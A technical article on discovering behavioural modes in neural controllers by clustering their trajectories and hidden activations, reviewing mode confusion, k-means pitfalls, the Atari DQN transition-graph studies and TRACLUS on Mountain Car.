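# Finding behavioural modes in learned controllers by clustering their trajectories and hidden states

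## What a behavioural mode is and how clustering proposes one

A behavioural mode is a stretch of operation in which a controller responds to its inputs by one rule, different from the rule it follows in other stretches. In conventional automation, engineers build in and name the modes. An airliner's autopilot has one mode for capturing a new altitude and others for picking up and then following the radio beam that marks the runway's centre line, and the pilots read the name of the active mode off a display. US federal regulations (eCFR, *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system*) require a means of indicating the current mode, any armed mode (one that waits for some condition before it takes over), transitions between modes, and reversions, in which the system drops back on its own to an earlier or default mode, and the position of a selector switch does not count as an indication.

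A neural controller has no such list of modes. Its designers train a network until it performs well, without specifying any modes or switches between them. The controller may still act by different rules at different times, and whoever supervises it still has to predict what it will do. Researchers therefore look for modes after training. They record the controller at work, use a clustering algorithm to sort the records into groups of similar items, and then try to work out what each group represents.

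### Modes, clusters and what the operator sees

The learned controller, or policy, is a trained neural network that maps observations to actions such as steering and braking. A trajectory is the time-ordered record of states and actions from one run of the controller. The network's hidden activations are the values of its internal units at one time step. A recurrent network carries some of these values, called its hidden state, forward to the next step as memory.

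A car with a recurrent policy might start to brake 60 metres short of a stationary vehicle in ordinary traffic, but only 35 metres short after ten minutes of empty road. It might then go back to 60 metres once it has met some traffic again, even though nobody programmed it to change when it brakes.

The policy is $a_t = \pi(o_t, h_t)$, where $o_t$ is the observation at time $t$, $h_t$ the hidden state and $a_t$ the action. For a fixed $h$, the policy is a function from observations to actions. Two moments belong to the same behavioural mode if their hidden states give functions that agree closely over the observations the car is likely to meet, and to different modes otherwise. By this definition, the late-braking mode has already begun while the road is still empty, even though the car is doing exactly what it would do in its ordinary mode. The idea is an old one in the study of interactive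 software. Bredereke and Lankenau (2004), in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, quote Harold Thimbleby's definition of a mode as a "mathematical function mapping commands to their meanings within the system".

A policy without memory always applies the same function to its current observation, so "different rules" can only mean that the function behaves differently in different regions of the observation space. For example, it might brake in proportion to closing speed in one region and ignore closing speed in another. This weaker sense of "mode" is the one that fits *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering* (Remman and Lekkas, 2024), which defines behaviour modes as consistent approaches or tactics in specific situations.

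A cluster is only a group that an algorithm has returned. An algorithm run on the car's logs might well return three clusters, one each for open road, following another vehicle, and braking. These are situations, and one rule could produce the behaviour in all of them, much as one thermostat rule produces both heating and idling. The algorithm could also put early and late braking in the same cluster, even though they follow different rules.

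A perceived mode is a state of the controller that an operator distinguishes from others and uses to predict the controller's behaviour. A driver who has noticed that the car is sluggish after the motorway has found roughly the right distinction. Another driver may distinguish a "day car" from a "night car" because she mostly meets empty roads at night, but her predictions will fail on a busy night. An operator does not need to distinguish every mode that a machine has. The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), the US regulator's guidance on the autopilot rule, calls for altitude capture to be displayed because a pilot's actions during that brief phase may affect the aircraft differently, but it lets manufacturers leave out the step from capturing the runway beam to tracking it.

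Mode confusion is a false belief about which mode a system is in, or about what that mode does. Bredereke and Lankenau illustrate it with a toy machine that has four modes and a user whose mental model of it has only three. If the user enters a, a, a, a, the machine outputs x, y, z, x, as the user expects. If the user enters a, b, a, a, the user expects the same output, but the machine gives x, y, z, z. The user's model stops matching the machine at the second input, but the user doesn't notice until the fourth. Similarly, the driver of the imaginary car forms a false belief somewhere on the empty road and has no evidence of the error until the car meets the next stationary lorry.

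*Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes a similar incident that happened to one of the pair. He had set his cruise control to 40 mph in slow, rainy traffic, later pressed the accelerator to drive at 60, and after about ten miles had forgotten the setting. On the exit ramp he lifted his foot to let the car glide. When it slowed to just under 40, the cruise control took over and the car sped into an intersection, which luckily was empty. Andre and Degani argue that to anticipate a machine, a person needs an accurate model of its states and transitions, a view of the events that trigger the transitions, and a way to track the current state. In their example, even a perfect model would not have helped a driver who had forgotten the last transition, because the controls looked the same whether the cruise control was only switched on or was engaged and overridden.

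The supervisor of a neural controller is worse off, because nobody has listed the controller's states. If the network does change modes, it does so without a command from the user and without feedback about the change. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) lists both among the common causes of mode confusion.

### The procedure, step by step

**Recording.** The researcher runs the policy many times and records each run. The starting conditions limit what the researcher can find later. If no run contains ten minutes of empty road, the data won't include the late braking. Remman and Lekkas, whose policy drives a simulated car out of a valley, started it from an even grid of 100 combinations of position and velocity to cover the whole state space.

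The choice of what to cluster probably matters more than the choice of algorithm. Clustering states tends to group moments when the controller faces similar situations. Clustering actions groups moments when it does the same thing, so it can't separate the car's two modes on an empty road, where both act alike. Hidden activations look more promising because, in a recurrent network, the hidden state must already encode the difference between early and late braking before the lorry appears. But the activations also encode speed, lane position and whatever else the network computes, and any of these may dominate the grouping. One can also cluster whole segments of a trajectory, which preserves the order of events but requires the researcher to decide where each segment begins and ends. Distances in metres and speeds in kilometres per hour have different spreads, and the variable with the larger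 spread will drive the result unless the researcher rescales them.

A layer of 64 units gives 64 numbers per time step. An **embedding** maps these numbers into fewer dimensions, two for a plot or perhaps a dozen for further analysis. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the data vary most and keeps the first few. Non-linear methods such as t-SNE, UMAP and PaCMAP arrange the points in the smaller space so that close neighbours stay close, and PaCMAP also uses pairs of more distant points to preserve the overall layout. Embedding before clustering can help because distances discriminate poorly in many dimensions, and several of a network's units may be constant or near-copies of others. But if the memory of the empty road accounts for very little of the total variance, PCA may discard it, even if nothing else separates the modes. *Drawing Lines in Psychological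 Space* (Pinto, Marques and Lopez, 2026), a study of clustering in psychology, used PCA only for plots for a related reason, which is that the directions of greatest variance need not match the group structure. Non-linear embeddings distort the data in other ways.

**Clustering.** The most common algorithm, k-means, needs the number of groups $k$ in advance. It looks for the partition of the data into groups $C_1, \dots, C_k$ that minimises

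$$J = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \sum_{x \in C_j} \lVert x - \mu_j \rVert^2,$$

where $\mu_j$ is the mean of the points in $C_j$. As *From A-to-Z Review of Clustering Validation Indices* (2024) describes it, the algorithm picks $k$ points at random as centres, assigns every point to its nearest centre and moves each centre to the mean of its points. It repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The end point can depend on the random start, so researchers usually run it several times and keep the partition with the lowest $J$. The same review notes that k-means does badly when clusters differ greatly in size. That is awkward here, since a rare mode is often the one a supervisor most needs to hear about.

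Hierarchical clustering, in its usual form, starts with every point as its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until one is left. Ward's method, a popular variant, merges the two groups that increase the within-group sum of squares least. The merges form a tree, which the researcher can cut lower for more clusters or higher for fewer.

Density-based methods define clusters as crowded regions separated by emptier space. The researcher sets a radius and a minimum number of neighbours. Points with enough neighbours inside the radius are core points, and core points within reach of one another form a cluster. A border point has too few neighbours but lies close to a core point. All other points are noise and belong to no cluster. Remman and Lekkas used a version of this method to cluster pieces of trajectories.

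To choose the number of clusters $k$ for k-means, researchers typically try a range of values. One guide is the elbow in the curve of $J$ against $k$, the bend after which adding clusters improves $J$ only slightly. Another is the average silhouette. A point's silhouette is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, where $a$ is its mean distance to the other points in its cluster and $b$ is its mean distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The average over all points approaches 1 when clusters are tight and far apart. Density-based methods don't take $k$ as an input, but their radius and neighbour count indirectly determine the number of clusters.

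**Naming and testing.** At first, the clusters have only numbers. The researcher looks at typical states or replays typical moments from each cluster and describes the behaviour, for example as "approaching", "recovering" or "hesitating". This takes knowledge of the task, and it can introduce an unnoticed claim, because calling a cluster "hesitating" claims much more than calling it "cluster 4". Remman and Lekkas are careful to call it a hypothesis that the agent performs one specific type of behaviour within each cluster, and they then alter the policy's actions in a suspicious region to see whether performance improves.

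### Why the step from cluster to mode needs an argument

k-means returns $k$ groups whatever the data look like. Suppose the car's logs contain speeds that lie perfectly evenly between 0 and 120 km/h. Asked for three groups, k-means at its optimum cuts the range at 40 and 80, and it is hard not to call the results town, country road and motorway. The fit even looks good. For evenly spread points on a line of length $L$, the lowest possible mean squared distance to the group centres is $L^2/(12k^2)$, so going from one group to two removes three quarters of the spread, and going to three removes eight ninths, with no groups there at all.

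Pinto and colleagues ran this kind of check in six dimensions, with 2,000 simulated observations per dataset. On random data with no group structure, the silhouette was poor for every $k$, between about 0.12 and 0.135, but still peaked at ten clusters. Plots of the ten average profiles looked like ten distinct types. Repeating the clustering exposed the lack of structure, because different random starts produced rather different partitions, with an adjusted Rand index (a chance-corrected score of agreement, 1 for identical partitions and about 0 for chance) of only 0.33.

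Spurious clusters can still be perfectly repeatable. The same study generated a single continuous cloud of points, long and thin because its variables were correlated. The silhouette score was highest for two clusters, at a modest 0.26, and every random start split the cloud into the same two halves, giving an adjusted Rand index of 1.00. Suppose the imaginary car's braking distance shrinks a little with each minute of empty road instead of dropping from 60 metres to 35. The car then has no distinct braking modes, but its logs may well form a similar elongated cloud, and k-means could report the same "early" and "late" braking modes on every run.

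Clustering can still recover real groups. When Pinto and colleagues simulated five well-separated groups, the silhouette peaked at the correct number, with a value of about 0.82, and the elbow was sharp. But clustering can also miss real groups. In another simulation, built to resemble laboratory measurements of five types of cell, the silhouette for ordinary k-means was highest at two clusters, partly because two of the cell types were designed to lie close together. *An Effective and Efficient Approach for Clusterability Evaluation* (2016) recommends checking whether data have any cluster structure before clustering them, which seems sensible and would catch the random data. This check would not show whether a controller's clusters correspond to different ways of behaving, since a car's logs might contain well-separated clusters for town and motorway even if the car brakes by the same rule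 in both.

Clusters nearly always differ significantly on the variables used to form them, because the algorithm has just maximised those differences. According to Pinto and colleagues, Chen and Witten showed in 2023 that standard significance tests on those variables produce too many false positives. Evidence for a mode therefore has to come from something other than these tests, and three questions cover most of what one would want to know.

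The most direct test of whether clusters are behavioural modes is whether the controller responds differently in each. For the car, one would load hidden states from two clusters into the simulator, present the same lorry at the same distance and speed, and compare where braking begins. If it begins at the same point, the clusters correspond to situations or something else the network represents. For a policy without memory, the nearest equivalent is to change one input slightly, such as closing speed, and see whether the action shifts by a different amount in each cluster.

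*Does it recur?* The simulations above repeated the clustering with only the algorithm's random start changed, which is the least demanding test. Harder tests use new recordings, a different algorithm, or a second network trained on the same task from a different training seed (the random number that fixes the initial weights and the chance events of training). A cluster that fails the last test can still be a real mode of the first network. If only one network in ten has a habit of braking late, its driver still needs to know about it, though the habit is little evidence about the other nine.

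A cluster's label is useful to an operator if people who see it predict the controller's behaviour better than people who don't, and if it appears early enough to act on. A "late braking" label on the dashboard is useful while the road is still empty, but almost useless once a lorry is 50 metres away. If the controller stays in a cluster for only a twentieth of a second at a time, a driver can't use the label, even if the controller responds differently in that cluster and the cluster recurs in every network.

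## Atari players: from activation clusters to a transition graph

The search for modes in a controller's hidden activations goes back largely to a study of networks that play Atari games. In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor (2016) mapped a network's activations during play and interpreted each cluster by eye. An extended version with the same title (Zahavy, Baram and Mannor, 2016) added an algorithm that forms the clusters automatically and connects them in a transition graph, whose nodes are clusters and whose edges show how often one cluster follows another.

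The players were deep Q-networks (DQNs). A DQN takes in the last few frames of the screen and outputs a number $Q(s,a)$ for each joystick action. This number estimates the total future reward if the player takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then plays on as usual, with rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. Training pushes $Q(s,a)$ towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state. The trained player picks the action with the highest $Q(s,a)$.

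The network has no memory beyond those few frames, so it can only have modes in the weaker sense. Its last hidden layer has 512 units, and each $Q(s,a)$ is a weighted sum of their activations. Two moments with nearly the same activations therefore get nearly the same action values, and usually the same action. But two moments that call for the same joystick move can still lie far apart in this layer, for instance because the predicted future score is high in one and low in the other.

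### A map of 120,000 moments

For each game, the researchers let a trained DQN play and recorded 120,000 game states in order, with the 512 activations for each. They reduced these activations to 50 dimensions with PCA and then to two with t-SNE, which can distort the large-scale layout of the points. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models* (Baram, Zahavy and Mannor, 2016), the same group's report on the automatic method, adds that the player made a random move 5% of the time.

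The resulting map has one point per moment of play. To interpret it, Zahavy and colleagues wrote game-specific code that extracted features from the screen, such as the player's position, the number of lives or the oxygen left, and coloured the points by these features. Clicking on a point showed the game frame and a saliency map, an image of the pixels to which the network's estimate was most sensitive. The researchers could also step forwards and backwards through the game from any point, and they drew the moves between states as arrows on a three-dimensional version of the map. They called a group of points with a clear way in and out an option, a temporally extended action with its own starting and stopping conditions.

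In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a layer of bricks at the top of the screen. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side so that the ball gets above the bricks, where it scores quickly with little risk of being lost. In clusters 1 to 3 on the Breakout map, the player is digging a tunnel on the left. The ball is heading for the tunnel in cluster 1, on the right of the screen in cluster 2, and bouncing back from the tunnel in cluster 3. Play stays within these clusters until the tunnel is open, then passes through a single point on the map into clusters 4 to 7, which differ in where the ball is relative to the bricks. The network's value estimate rises as the tunnel gets deeper and peaks when it opens.

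Individually, these clusters are situations, since they differ in the position and direction of the ball. The three digging clusters together are a better candidate for a mode, but the one-way passage out of them is weak evidence. Bricks don't grow back within a screen, so any player will stay in "no tunnel yet" states until a tunnel opens or the game ends. The preference for the left side does come from the network. Testing whether the network also moves the paddle by a different rule once the tunnel exists would require showing it the same ball position and angle with and without a tunnel, then comparing the paddle's movements.

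A bug in the emulator, the program that runs the old game, sometimes lets the ball through a tunnel that is not fully carved. The network's activations at these moments form a separate cluster, cluster 7, and its value estimates are as high as for the other tunnel states. Zahavy and colleagues take this as a sign that the representation follows the dynamics of the game and not only its pixels. The separate cluster may be weak evidence for that, because a ball above an unbroken row of bricks also looks unusual. The high value is better evidence, since it means that the network has learned what tends to follow. Either way, the map revealed an event that nobody had thought to look for, which is much of what such a method is meant to do.

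The Seaquest map shows the most mode-like behaviour. The player steers a submarine, shoots enemies, picks up divers and has to surface for oxygen. Surfacing with at least one diver on board refills the tank, but the player loses a life by surfacing with none. The DQN scored about 5,000 points, while human experts score about 100,000. Its map divides mainly by oxygen level and by whether the submarine is carrying a diver. If it is, the DQN keeps shooting until oxygen becomes critical and then surfaces. If it isn't, the submarine rises close to the surface as oxygen runs down and stays there, shooting, without ever surfacing completely. This difference depends on a few pixels that indicate the diver, so clustering whole screens by their pixels could easily have missed it.

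In the main refuelling sequence, play enters at one of two places on the map, depending on how much oxygen remains when the submarine picks up the diver, and always leaves through the same cluster. But a second group of refuelling states includes moments when the submarine went up with plenty of oxygen left. The saliency maps suggest that the network sometimes misidentified a diver as an enemy and shot at it. The network never collected more than two divers, and having one on board did not raise its value estimates. The label "refuelling" alone would probably lead a reader to overestimate how well the network had learned the game.

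In Pacman, the clusters correspond to places in the maze and to the number of bricks left to eat. The player went for the four bonus bricks in the corners in a fixed order, starting at the bottom left and then moving to the top right. One cluster contains moments spent hiding from the ghosts in the top left corner, and another contains moments when a box worth 100 points is on screen. The network gave the states with the box a lower value than the states around them. Training had clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, so the box earned no more reward than an ordinary brick.

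Some clusters do not correspond to behavioural modes. Three of the Seaquest clusters contain stages of the animation that plays when the submarine is destroyed, and one of the Breakout clusters contains only opening states, where the program fills in blank frames because there is no history yet.

Reviewers of *Graying the black box* for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which published the paper, raised some fair objections. One asked how the analysis differed from the t-SNE map of the same layer that DQN's developers had already published. Another found the results convincing but the process largely manual, and noticed that related states were often spread over several clusters with unclear boundaries. If the boundaries are unclear, the clusters depend partly on the judgment of the researcher who draws them.

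### Clustering with a time window

The automatic method removes that decision, or at least moves it elsewhere. Its output is a Semi Aggregated Markov Decision Process (SAMDP). A Markov decision process is the standard model of a task like these games, made up of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from state to state, and rewards. A graph of an Atari game in this form would have far too many states and single actions to follow. The SAMDP replaces the states with clusters and the single actions with "skills" that lead from one cluster to another.

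Zahavy and colleagues cluster moments using three numbers: the two t-SNE coordinates and the network's value estimate, all rescaled to the same spread. Because the value estimate is an input, the clusters partly group moments by estimated value. They also tried clustering the activations without t-SNE, but chose these three numbers because they were fast to use and gave good-looking results.

Ordinary k-means ignores time, so the labels can flicker when play runs along the boundary between two clusters. The researchers changed the assignment step to take neighbouring moments into account. With a window of $w$ steps either side, the moment $x_t$ goes to the cluster

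$$c(x_t) = \arg\min_i \sum_{s=t-w}^{t+w} \lVert x_s - \mu_i \rVert^2,$$

where $\mu_i$ is the centre of cluster $i$. With $w=0$ this is ordinary k-means. The sum can be split into two parts,

$$\sum_{s=t-w}^{t+w} \lVert x_s - \bar{x}_t \rVert^2 + (2w+1)\,\lVert \bar{x}_t - \mu_i \rVert^2,$$

where $\bar{x}_t$ is the average of the points in the window. The first part is the same for every cluster and can't affect the choice. So the rule amounts to smoothing the path with a moving average and giving each moment the label of the centre nearest to the smoothed path.

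Smoothing removes flicker, but it also removes any real mode much shorter than the window, and it can create visits that never happened. Suppose three clusters have their centres at 0, 5 and 10 on a line, and play jumps straight from 0 to 10. With $w=1$, the window around the last moment before the jump contains 0, 0 and 10. The sums of squared distances to the three centres are 100, 75 and 200, so smoothing assigns that moment to the middle cluster. It does the same with the first moment after the jump. The graph then shows a two-step stop at a cluster that play never visited. Such jumps occur on the Seaquest map, where play leaps from the low-oxygen clusters to a distant refuelling area.

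A skill in this model is any move from one cluster to another. It starts when play enters cluster $i$ and ends when play reaches cluster $j$. Baram and colleagues estimate each skill's length and reward by averaging over all its occurrences. They ignore skills shorter than two steps and cut transitions with a probability below 0.1. They acknowledge that the model gives little information about the policy within a skill, and that any artefacts of the clustering method carry over to the skills. Under this definition, even a player that moves at random has skills if its cluster label ever changes.

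The finished graph for Breakout largely reproduced the clusters that the researchers had found by hand, including the tunnel digging. *Visualizing Dynamics* (Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor, 2016) used an early version of the method, with 20 clusters and a window of two steps. In Breakout, cluster 10 had one main exit, and its average frame clearly showed the player carving the left tunnel. Clusters 6 and 16 had several exits, and their average frames were blurred. Zahavy and colleagues suggest this may be because a cluster can contain more than one "real" state. The model then shows a player that chooses at random between several skills, even if the network is completely predictable. A cluster with many exits is therefore a good place to look for two modes that the algorithm has merged.

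The graphs have few edges, and the researchers read this as a sign that the clusters are localised in time. Pruning causes some of this sparsity. If no surviving transition has a probability below 0.1, a cluster can have at most ten exits.

### A gridworld where the features decide

Zahavy and colleagues also built a toy example with skills they knew in advance. An agent in a maze has to walk to a ball and come back. Its state is $(x, y, b)$, where $x$ and $y$ give its position and $b$ is 0 before it reaches the ball and 1 afterwards. In the same corridor, it walks one way when $b=0$ and the other way when $b=1$. Since $b$ switches the rule the agent follows, the two behaviours are modes in the full sense for an observer who sees only positions.

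Clustering by position fails here. The way out and the way back overlap, so each cluster contains moments from both, and the clusters do not line up with the skills. Including $b$ as a third coordinate would hardly help in a large maze, because it shifts a point by only one unit when positions differ by dozens. The researchers instead changed the features to

$$\phi(x,y) = \begin{cases} (x, y) & \text{if } b = 0,\\ (2L - x,\; y) & \text{if } b = 1,\end{cases}$$

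where $L$ is the width of the maze. This puts a mirror image of the maze next to the original and moves the whole return journey into it. If the maze is 10 cells wide, the cell $(3, 4)$ stays at $(3, 4)$ on the way out but becomes $(17, 4)$ on the way back. The same kind of clustering now separates the two journeys, and the transitions between clusters follow the agent's actual plan.

The agent is the same in both analyses. The second one works because the researchers already knew that $b$ mattered and chose features that put its two values far apart. Nobody has that knowledge about a trained network, so the Atari work relies on the network's last layer having already separated the values that matter. The diver in Seaquest suggests that this sometimes happens. But training only requires the layer to separate states whose action values differ, so a given switch may not stand out on the map,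 particularly after PCA and t-SNE have reduced 512 numbers to two.

### Choosing a model, and beating random clusters

The researchers built models for all 77 combinations of 15 to 25 clusters and windows of 1 to 7 steps. They found larger models too cumbersome to analyse and smaller ones too simple. Since they chose the number of clusters mostly for readability, it doesn't show that a DQN has about twenty modes. To pick one combination, the researchers scored every model on four criteria.

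The value error asks whether the model predicts the same future rewards as the network does. A model with transition probabilities $P$, skill rewards $r$ and skill lengths $k$ implies a value for every cluster through $v = r + \gamma^k P v$. The criterion compares these values with the network's own estimates, averaged within each cluster:

$$\text{VMSE} = \frac{\lVert v_{\text{DQN}} - v_{\text{SAMDP}} \rVert}{\lVert v_{\text{DQN}} \rVert}.$$

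(The papers print the solution as $(I + \gamma^k P)^{-1} r$, but the plus sign should be a minus, so this is presumably a misprint.) Inertia is the k-means objective $J$. The intensity factor compares transitions that leave a cluster with transitions that stay inside it. Baram and colleagues invert it so that larger is better, but both versions favour long stays. Entropy is low when the next cluster is easy to predict from the current one.

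These criteria conflict, because a narrow window gives compact clusters but complicated transitions, while a wide one gives longer stays in each cluster but looser clusters. The researchers ranked all the models on each criterion, then took the top model from each of the four lists, then the top two, and so on until some model appeared in all four. This avoids having to weigh inertia against entropy, but the selected model is a compromise, and the procedure doesn't check whether its clusters correspond to different rules of play.

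To test significance, the researchers built 10,000 models from random clusters, and none scored better than the chosen one. Zahavy and colleagues add "for all the evaluation criteria", which could mean only that no random model scored better on all four at once. Baram and colleagues write "for any", which is the stronger claim that no random model scored better on even one.

Even the stronger result is weak evidence that the clusters are modes. If moments are assigned to 20 clusters at random, the next moment falls in the same cluster one time in twenty, so the average stay lasts $1/(1 - 1/20)$, or about 1.05 steps. Every random cluster also has its centre near the middle of the map, so inertia is about as bad as it can be, and the next cluster is almost impossible to predict. A square grid laid over the map would do much better than this because play mostly moves between neighbouring points,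 but its squares would not be modes. The test rules out only that the clusters are unrelated to the data, which was already unlikely because k-means had fitted them to it.

A more demanding comparison would run the same procedure on the activations of an untrained network shown the same games. Consecutive screens look alike, so even a network with random weights would produce some clusters that its activations stay in for a long time and leave in predictable ways. Any further structure in the trained network's activations could then be attributed to training.

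The extended paper includes one stronger check. The researchers split the games into training and test sets, and used the training games to estimate which move from each cluster had the highest expected reward. The best-scoring test games followed these recommendations more closely than the worst-scoring ones. So the clusters carry some information about how well a game is going, which random clusters would not.

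### Handing over to a human

In their last experiment, the researchers propose an "eject button" that could use that information to signal when a human operator should take over from the network. They built a SAMDP from 100 games and estimated two sets of transition probabilities, one from the highest-scoring games and one from the lowest-scoring. They followed 60 new games on the graph, assigning each moment to its nearest cluster. They pressed the button and stopped a game as soon as its transitions became more likely under the low-scoring set than under the high-scoring one.

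The games that ran to the end had higher average scores than the full set of 60. Their average was 400, compared with 293, in Breakout (36% higher), 6,780, compared with 5,641, in Seaquest (20%) and 241, compared with 230, in Pacman (4.7%).

The average went up because the button removed games that were going badly. Baram and colleagues call this a performance improvement, but nobody took over from the network, and it didn't play any better. The button is still useful if the warning comes early enough, but the averages don't show how many games it stopped or how much time a human would have had. They also don't show that the clusters were necessary, since an alarm triggered by a sudden drop in the network's value estimate might have done as well. An operator would also learn from the button only that something is wrong. A readable mode label could help someone taking over a submarine low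 on oxygen by showing whether the network was about to surface or to hover just below.

### What followed

Later researchers mostly kept the graph and changed how they grouped the states. In *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Topin and Veloso (2019) group states that the policy treats alike and that lead to states it also treats alike, and draw the transitions between groups. This criterion is closer to the definition of a behavioural mode than nearness on a t-SNE map is. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes CAPS, a 2022 method that forms the groups with a decision tree. It also describes a 2024 method that represents each state by logical statements, which give the graph's nodes readable names. In *ASAP*, Bekkemoen and Langseth (2023) also simplify the state space to summarise a policy for end users.

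In *Enhancing Interpretability in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Semantic Clustering*, Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2025) also cluster the network's internal features, but they build the dimension reduction and clustering into its training. They do this to avoid the instability of t-SNE and the manual annotation that the 2016 study needed. Their method can't be used to inspect a controller that was trained without it.

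Some later writers overlook the transition graph and seem to know only the conference paper. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says that Zahavy and colleagues "do not directly construct graphs". Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026) write in *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* that the clustering "did not explicitly consider temporal transition structures". Both cite the conference version, which has no automatic clustering, though the researchers did draw transitions as arrows and use them to decide what counted as an option. The extended version uses time in the clustering rule, in two of the four selection criteria and in the graph. Yasui and colleagues choose the number of clusters by minimising the entropy of the transitions, which is very nearly how Ben Zrihem and colleagues picked their Atari model ten years earlier.

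## Mountain Car: one policy, 17 clusters or 42

The Atari researchers clustered single moments of play from games where the best move is usually unknown. Remman and Lekkas clustered pieces of trajectories from Mountain Car, a task small enough that one can work out what a good driver would do and compare the policy with it.

The task, which Gymnasium's *Mountain Car Continuous* specifies in full, puts a car in a valley with its goal near the top of the right-hand hill, at position 0.45. At each step the policy sees the position $x$ and velocity $v$ and chooses a force $a$ between −1 (full throttle left) and 1 (full throttle right). The car then moves by

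$$v_{t+1} = v_t + 0.0015\,a_t - 0.0025\cos(3x_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + v_{t+1}.$$

The engine can add at most 0.0015 to the velocity in one step, but the steepest part of the hill takes away 0.0025, so a car at rest at the bottom, near $x=-0.52$, can't drive straight up. It has to back up the left slope first and use the descent to gain energy. In other states the car already has enough energy, and backing up would waste time.

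The standard task starts the car at rest at a position between −0.6 and −0.4, so Remman and Lekkas's grid of 100 start states also covers situations that ordinary runs might rarely reach.

### From 64 activations to 13 numbers

They recorded the 64 activations of the network's second-to-last layer at every time step. PCA showed that 13 directions account for 99.9% of the variance, so they used PaCMAP to reduce the 64 numbers to 13. But PaCMAP works differently from PCA, so the 99.9% doesn't measure how much PaCMAP keeps.

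PaCMAP arranges points in the lower-dimensional space to minimise a weighted sum over three kinds of pairs. If $d$ is the squared distance between two points in that space, the term for a pair of close neighbours in the original data is $d/(10+d)$, the term for a pair at moderate distance is $d/(10000+d)$, and the term for a pair of non-neighbours is $1/(1+d)$. The first two terms pull points together and the last pushes them apart. The neighbour term flattens out quickly, rising from 0 to 0.9 as $d$ grows from 0 to 90, but only to 0.99 by the time $d$ reaches 990. Once two neighbours are far apart, moving them further apart adds almost nothing to the sum, so PaCMAP could plausibly widen a sparse region in the data into a gap.

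That matters here because the data probably have few real gaps. The policy has no memory, so all 64 activations are continuous functions of $x$ and $v$ alone. They therefore lie on a curved two-dimensional sheet in a 64-dimensional space. Gaps between clusters can appear where the recorded runs seldom went, where the network stretches the sheet, or where the embedding splits it.

### How TRACLUS groups pieces of trajectories

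They used TRACLUS for the clustering, an algorithm that Lee, Han and Whang developed in *Trajectory Clustering* (2007) for data such as hurricane tracks and elk movements. Two hurricanes may follow the same path for a few days and then separate, and an algorithm that compares whole tracks would miss the shared stretch.

TRACLUS first replaces each trajectory with a chain of straight line segments. It extends a line along the trajectory point by point and cuts when describing the line and its errors would take more bits than describing the original steps. About 80% of these cuts match the best possible ones, according to Lee and colleagues.

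It then measures how far apart any two segments are by adding three distances. Suppose the ends of the shorter segment lie at heights $l_1$ and $l_2$ from the line through the longer one. The perpendicular distance is

$$d_\perp = \frac{l_1^2 + l_2^2}{l_1 + l_2}.$$

For the parallel distance, TRACLUS projects both ends of the shorter segment onto the line through the longer one and takes the smallest distance from either projected point to either end of the longer segment. The angle distance is the length of the shorter segment times $\sin\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two directions of travel. If $\theta$ is 90° or more, the angle distance is the full length of the shorter segment.

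For example, a long segment runs from (0, 0) to (10, 0) and a short one from (2, 1) to (6, 4). The perpendicular distance is $(1+16)/5 = 3.4$, the parallel distance is 2 and the angle distance is 3, for a total of 8.4. If the short segment runs the other way, the angle distance rises to 5 and the total to 10.4. Very short segments have a tiny angle distance whichever way they point, so they can link two groups that have little in common.

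The grouping step applies density-based clustering to segments instead of points. Its parameters are a radius $\varepsilon$ and a minimum number of neighbours, MinLns, which counts the segment itself. The original algorithm also discards any cluster whose segments come from too few trajectories, so it would drop a behaviour that appeared in only one run.

To choose $\varepsilon$, TRACLUS counts the neighbours $N_\varepsilon(L_i)$ of each segment $L_i$, divides each count by the sum of all the counts to get $p_i$, and looks for the radius that minimises the entropy

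$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i .$$

With a very small radius every segment has only itself as a neighbour, and with a very large one every segment has all the others. The counts are equal in both cases, so the entropy is at its maximum. The entropy is lower at a radius in between, where some regions are crowded and others sparse. Lee and colleagues recommend setting MinLns one to three above the average number of neighbours, but don't claim these values are optimal. For the hurricanes this method gave a radius of 31 and a MinLns of 5 to 7, and they chose 30 and 6 by looking at the results. Remman and Lekkas set MinLns by rounding the average up.

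They also added a greedy rule that forces noise segments into clusters, so every stretch of driving gets a label, even stretches the algorithm had found to be unlike anything else. They list refining this rule as future work.

### Seventeen clusters or forty-two

TRACLUS found 17 clusters in the 64 raw activations and 42 in the 13 PaCMAP dimensions, using the same policy and runs. Many of the boundaries between the 17 clusters reappear among the 42, so the second result looks partly like a finer division of the first. An agreement score such as the adjusted Rand index would show how far this is true.

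Remman and Lekkas prefer the 42 clusters. One of the 17 clusters mixes at least three behaviours: accelerating right while moving right, accelerating left while still moving right, and accelerating left while moving left. Many of the other 16 also mix behaviours. They hypothesise that PaCMAP arranges the activations in a way that suits TRACLUS, and say that explaining why needs further work.

The extra clusters could also come from a change of scale. TRACLUS decides where to cut a path by comparing description lengths, which it calculates from logarithms of distance, so the cuts depend on the units. A path through (0, 0), (20, 1) and (40, 0) takes about 7.3 bits to describe as one line plus the deviations from it, and 8.6 bits as two lines, so TRACLUS leaves it whole. The same path drawn ten times larger takes 17.3 bits as one line and 15.3 as two, so TRACLUS cuts it in the middle. PaCMAP's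 output has no natural units, and different cuts give the grouping step different segments.

An easy control would be to run TRACLUS on the first 13 principal components. These keep nearly all the variance, so most distances would barely change and TRACLUS should find about 17 clusters. That result would mean the extra clusters come from PaCMAP's rearrangement or its scale. If TRACLUS instead found about 42, having fewer dimensions would be enough to explain the difference.

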